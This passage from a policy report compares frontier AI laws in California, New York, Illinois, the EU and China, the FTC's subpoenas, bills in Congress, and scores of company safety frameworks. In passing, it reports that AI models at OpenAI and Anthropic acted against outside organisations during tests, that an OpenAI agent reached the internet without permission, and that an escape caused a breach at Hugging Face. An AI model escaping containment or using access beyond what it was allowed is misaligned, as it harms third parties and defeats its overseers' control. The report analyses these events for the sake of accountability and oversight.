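| RAISE Act (New York) | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

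Illinois relies more on inspection. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and yearly independent audits of large frontier developers start in 2028. Auditors routinely check whether a developer has broken its promises, whereas an attorney general usually learns of a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company itself.

Two projects like the 26-week example could start and finish between one yearly audit and the next. The auditor would then depend on the company's records, much as the AI Office does. Audits should therefore work best for promises that leave a written record, such as a list of people with access to the weights, and less well for judgements made in a meeting, such as how large a safety margin to use.

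The federal government could also weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in December 2025 that suggests several ways to do this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that one of them involves the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government would need a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

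### How the law turns a promise into a duty

The most unusual part of the state laws is that developers must follow their own frameworks. Suppose the developer in the example had a model large enough for California's law to apply, and had promised in its framework to run tests at 25%, 50% and 75% of planned compute. If it skipped the test at 50%, the attorney general would need to prove only that the company had broken its promise, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone had been hurt.

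If a developer's framework promised tests "at appropriate intervals", the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a single test in 16 weeks was inappropriate, probably against expert witnesses paid by the developer. The law can therefore penalise the more careful developer, because one that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises "regular" tests and runs two may not have.

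This gives companies a strong incentive to promise less and a reason to change a promise before they break it. All three state laws allow 30 days to publish a material change, so a company could relax a limit, continue training, and publish and explain the change weeks later, when the training run might already have ended.

There is no clear evidence yet that the laws have had this effect. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason, and it had expanded other parts of its policy by adding public risk reports. The incentive still exists, because a lawyer reviewing the old promise in January 2026 would have had to warn that breaking it could now be illegal.

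Companies can also split their promises between documents, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If a company puts its firmest promises in a document that isn't its legal framework, the attorney general may be unable to enforce them under the duty to comply.

Legislators could set minimum standards, such as a maximum interval between tests, so that a vague framework would no longer protect a company that tested too little. But a fixed interval could go out of date as quickly as the companies' own early testing intervals did.

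The EU's approach gives companies less discretion, because the code requires measurable risk tiers and Article 55 applies even if a company has promised little. But to enforce it, the Commission must show that the company's safety work was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that it skipped a scheduled test.

### False safety statements and the FTC

A promise that the law does not require can still have legal consequences if it misleads customers, because federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. The FTC generally considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This rule covers blog posts, advertisements and voluntary safety policies, even without a new AI law.

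In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency had begun its inquiry that summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

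The FTC's case would be strongest if a company made a factual claim that was false at the time. For example, if a developer told business customers that it monitored every test with reduced safeguards, and its staff knew that it didn't, the agency could compare the claim with the company's records. A promise that a company makes honestly and later withdraws publicly is much harder to challenge. Anthropic's old promise to pause is probably such a promise, because the policy said it could change and the company announced the change.

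A claim must also be material, meaning that it would affect customers' choices, and this is hard to show for claims about training. Few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer protects unfinished checkpoints, though a hospital or bank might if it shares sensitive data with the company. The FTC can also act against unfair practices even when there is no false statement, but it then generally has to show substantial harm to consumers. Most of the companies and agencies that the models attacked were not customers, so this law does not easily cover harm to them.

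Even if the FTC won, it usually couldn't fine a company for a first deception. It would normally obtain an order requiring the company to stop, and could seek penalties if the company broke it. Such an order could still be demanding, because it can require regular outside assessments for many years.

The ban on deception shares a weakness with the state laws, since a company that says nothing about its safety practices can't easily mislead anyone about them. But staying silent can be hard, because large customers often ask for safety information and the state laws require big developers to publish a framework. Once a company has to say something, the ban discourages it from exaggerating.

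### Bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law regulating the development of frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would affect training.

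| Proposal | Main rule | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Probably little, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Mostly indirect, since approval comes at the end |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Direct |

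The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would clearly apply during a training run. An evaluator working inside the company could see the week 16 results at the same time as its staff. A limit on the growth of capabilities could delay the next run, a step Anthropic took voluntarily in November. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule would fit the Hugging Face breach well, because liability would depend on who was harmed rather than whether the model was for sale. However, most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, and the draft has just one Republican backer.

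Under the MONITOR Act, a company could finish training a dangerous model and use it internally while waiting for approval. A possible refusal would still influence decisions during training, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model they expected the government to reject.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A four-day violation could reach California's maximum penalty, and one lasting through the example's 16 weeks of pretraining could cost $28 million. Daily penalties suit training better than a single sum because they give a company a reason to stop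 a violation quickly.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This should improve the bills' chances when their sponsors reintroduce them, but President Trump could veto them.

### China's rules

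China's binding rules mostly concern services for the public. The government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to obtain training data lawfully. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they leave out internal models, much as release-based rules do elsewhere. Voluntary commitments cover more of the development process. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance, which include testing models and protecting data and infrastructure. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks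 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of some models overseas but not foreign users' access through websites or apps. It would not require companies to test models for dangerous abilities during training.

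## How closely firms' frameworks match what was asked of them

Regulators have only begun to question companies about their safety work, so most public judgements of safety frameworks come from nonprofits and academics. Some have checked which companies published a framework, and others have scored the commitments in the frameworks.

### Who has published a framework

Twenty organisations have now made the Seoul Commitments, including four that joined after the original 16. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and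 Zhipu AI.

That list dates from December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026. The index didn't cover the other four. Twelve of 20 is therefore the best available count for December 2026, though one of the smaller signatories may have published since.

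None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI) is among the 12. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Mistral did not, and the reviewers credited it with some ability to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from internal use. They attributed its rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to its own leadership on safety. But Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and following domestic rules doesn't fulfil that promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no framework either, but they never made the Seoul Commitments.

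Mistral has signed the EU Code, which may let it keep its framework confidential. It could therefore comply with the Code and still break its Seoul promise.

The signatories had promised not only to publish a framework but also to state in it their thresholds for intolerable risk. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the 12 frameworks contained capability thresholds at the end of 2025, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only seven companies, about a third of the signatories, had published both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count is generous, because it includes DeepMind, which said only that it "may" put development on hold.

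Companies have said little about whether they follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs, based on their own survey responses. OpenAI was still implementing its framework, and the status of Google DeepMind's and Meta's was unclear. These answers are hard to compare because a less demanding framework is easier to implement. Eight months later, the institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

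### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed study of the frameworks' content comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds known and unknown dangers, and works out how they could cause harm.
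- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** how it protects the model and checks that the protections work.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public learns.

SaferAI scores a framework 0% on a practice it doesn't mention and 100% on one it treats in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which reported on an earlier edition. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

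The study also calculated the total score of a hypothetical company that matched the highest scorer among the 12 companies on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median total. On the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk, for example, it would get 75%, the same as Anthropic. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% on that criterion, and the median was zero.

| Dimension | Median | Best practice combined | Gap in percentage points |
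|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The 54% shows that companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that at least one competitor has already written down. But a company that adopted all of them would still fall far short of SaferAI's standard.

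Stelling and colleagues found three weaknesses in almost every framework. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet listed. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. For protection against loss of control, the companies mostly described research still to be done. This last finding looks prescient, because within eight months models at OpenAI and Anthropic had acted against outside organisations during tests.

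Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", particularly in rules about pausing development, because they make it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitments. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

### The White House promises

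An earlier set of commitments gives some idea of how well companies keep their promises. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering matters such as testing, cybersecurity and public reporting. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each.

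For each indicator, a company got one point if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

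The companies did far worse on protecting model weights, averaging only 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of the 48 possible points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any.

Some of those zeros are weak evidence about a company's security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of the 11 companies largely don't develop their own models, so a promise to protect model weights never suited them well. The study recommends tailoring commitments to particular kinds of company. Meta's zero is more notable because the company was one of the largest developers in the group and still published too little to earn a point.

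The result is also old, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, five months before Anthropic described its ASL-3 controls. OpenAI has since published more about its own protections. Those two companies might well score higher today, but their new documents wouldn't change the other 11 companies' zeros.

### The 2026 index

The latest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, which uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and the harm that products already cause. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and 2.0 is a C. The table shows the overall scores alongside those from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

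| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

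The scores of the top three firms barely changed, although all three had revised or added to their frameworks in the meantime. The drops among lower-ranked firms are harder to interpret. The institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel, so part of the change may come from the new method.

The framework grades are more relevant here than the overall scores, which also reflect matters that none of the codes requires, such as child safety and whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Even so, the lowest framework grades are lenient. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, but they got a D- because the reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments and having safety teams.

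The reviewers found that the firms' thresholds were rarely quantitative and that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause.

None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use. It said that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period, much as in the six-month calendar described earlier.

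### Frameworks rewritten since the studies

Companies have since replaced several of the documents that SaferAI scored in December 2025. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic, the top scorer, has issued five new versions of its policy, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. Its 34% score was therefore for an earlier policy that still contained the promise to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

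Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. An analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the new version raises the recommended security for models that people could misuse to a new "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which fixes much of the weakness in the earlier recommendation of RAND's SL2. The analysis calls the new governance section thin and still finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

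OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May in response to the new laws, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that a model called Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI seems not to have published the finished rewrite yet. Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks, so at least four of the 12 documents that SaferAI scored are out of date, and a fifth soon will be.

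### OpenAI's framework beside the EU Code

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the rules, which makes it a useful test of how closely a company follows them. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework the company gives the AI Office.

OpenAI's framework has a narrower scope than the code, which covers a model's whole life. OpenAI applies its risk assessment and mitigation processes to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models in internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It says assessment "may take place" during development. It also describes quick tests between full assessments, triggered, for example, by an updated release or a reason to think a model's risk has changed, but neither example is tied to the progress of a training run.

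Harmful manipulation is another mismatch. The code requires measurable risk tiers for it, but OpenAI's framework has only a heading for manipulation, with no tiers defined under it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often deals with this risk better than testing a model beforehand. The code doesn't let a signatory skip the tiers for that reason, though the argument may be true of influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over time. The framework's confidential version may contain more, but only the AI Office can check.

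The framework is firmer on security. OpenAI describes encrypted weights, approval by more than one person, regular access reviews, and outside assessments of its controls. It also says that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that a model can't normally send data out. OpenAI published that sentence within about a week of one of its agents first reaching the internet without permission. The words "by default" probably protect OpenAI from a charge that it broke its own framework, since it did have a sandbox. Most scoring schemes would give OpenAI credit for this commitment, even though it did little to help Hugging Face.

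### Objections to the scores

All these studies grade documents, so a company with excellent security will score badly if its documents are terse, and good writing may raise a company's score. For example, the July index gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI's agents had already begun to misbehave in training by then, but nobody outside the company could have known.

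Wang and colleagues accept that companies may be keeping promises they haven't documented, since only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made the commitments in public and say they support transparency. The method also lets each company control its own score. A company can have good reasons to hide the details of its security, but it could probably confirm that it has an insider threat programme without making theft easier.

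Marking companies down for not disclosing their practices makes sense if the score measures accountability, but works poorly if it measures safety. The 17% score for weight security reflects how little companies had proved, not how easy their weights were to steal. The Future of Life Institute instead leaves spending on weight security out of its index because companies so rarely disclose it. That avoids unfair zeros, but it also means companies lose nothing by not disclosing their spending.

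Stelling and colleagues have a stronger reason to grade the text, because they are studying what companies have committed to. A vague sentence in a legally binding framework is a weakness even if the company behaves well. They list two limitations: scoring is subjective, and companies' practices may differ from their documents.

A company might also object to SaferAI's criteria, which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have decades of accident records. An engine maker can estimate how often a part will fail because thousands of identical parts have already flown. No developer can do that for a model more capable than any before it, so if developers must state an acceptable probability of catastrophe, the number they give may be unreliable.

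Stelling and colleagues reply that frontier AI may need more foresight than those industries did. Aviation became safer by learning from crashes, but an engineered pandemic might leave no chance to learn from it. They also argue that the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI calls this a distant goal and doubts that the argument can be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

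The borrowed standard therefore seems a reasonable goal but too strict as a pass mark, so a score of 34% should not be read as a failure. The letter grades support this caution. Anthropic's framework got about a third of the marks from SaferAI but a B- from the Future of Life Institute, which used SaferAI's indicators. The policy had changed between the two assessments, but the version reviewers graded in July lacked the promise to pause, so most of the difference must come from the grading scales.

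Low scores may also reflect a young field, as Stelling and colleagues concede. This explanation seems to fit risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reach only 39%, probably because researchers are still inventing the methods. It seems to fit governance less well, since the best practices combined reach 75% there while the typical company scores 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or involve their internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The field's youth also doesn't explain why companies removed promises they had already made. The study found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

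The scores also pull against the law, since SaferAI rewards the precise promises that California's law gives companies a reason to avoid.

### The duties side by side

The table compares the rules with three companies' frameworks. "Required" means that a law or code obliges everyone it covers, including companies that signed the EU Code, to act. "Promised" means that companies have committed themselves to act. "Mentioned" means that the text recommends action, or raises the subject but leaves companies to decide what to do. "Absent" means that no specific provision is apparent.

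The Anthropic column refers to version 3.4 of its policy, and the OpenAI column refers to both of its frameworks. The Google DeepMind column refers to version 3.0 of its framework, with the changes reported in 3.1.

| Duty | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code | SB 53 (California) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in training | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Promised |
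| Stopping rule | Absent | Promised | Required | Absent | Promised | Promised | Mentioned |
| Data checks | Mentioned | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Weight security | Mentioned | Promised | Required | Mentioned | Promised | Promised | Promised |
| Containment | Mentioned | Absent | Required | Mentioned | Mentioned | Promised | Mentioned |
| Incident reports | Mentioned | Absent | Required | Required | Absent | Promised | Mentioned |

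The largest gap is in data checks. Only the EU Code requires companies to look for tampering, and none of the three companies' frameworks promises to do so. OpenAI's mentions training data only as something to protect from theft or compromise. The next largest gap is in testing during training. Google DeepMind promises to detect dangerous capabilities "throughout the model lifecycle", but none of the three companies now ties its tests to fixed amounts of training compute. The stopping rules are weaker than they look in the table, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's both make allowances for competitors. Containment is the most worrying gap in practice, because the one company that promised it had the most serious escape. Anthropic's blank for incident reports matters less, because the company covers its legal duties in separate documents. California's column has only one "Required", but a company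 would also be bound there by any firmer promise in its legal framework.
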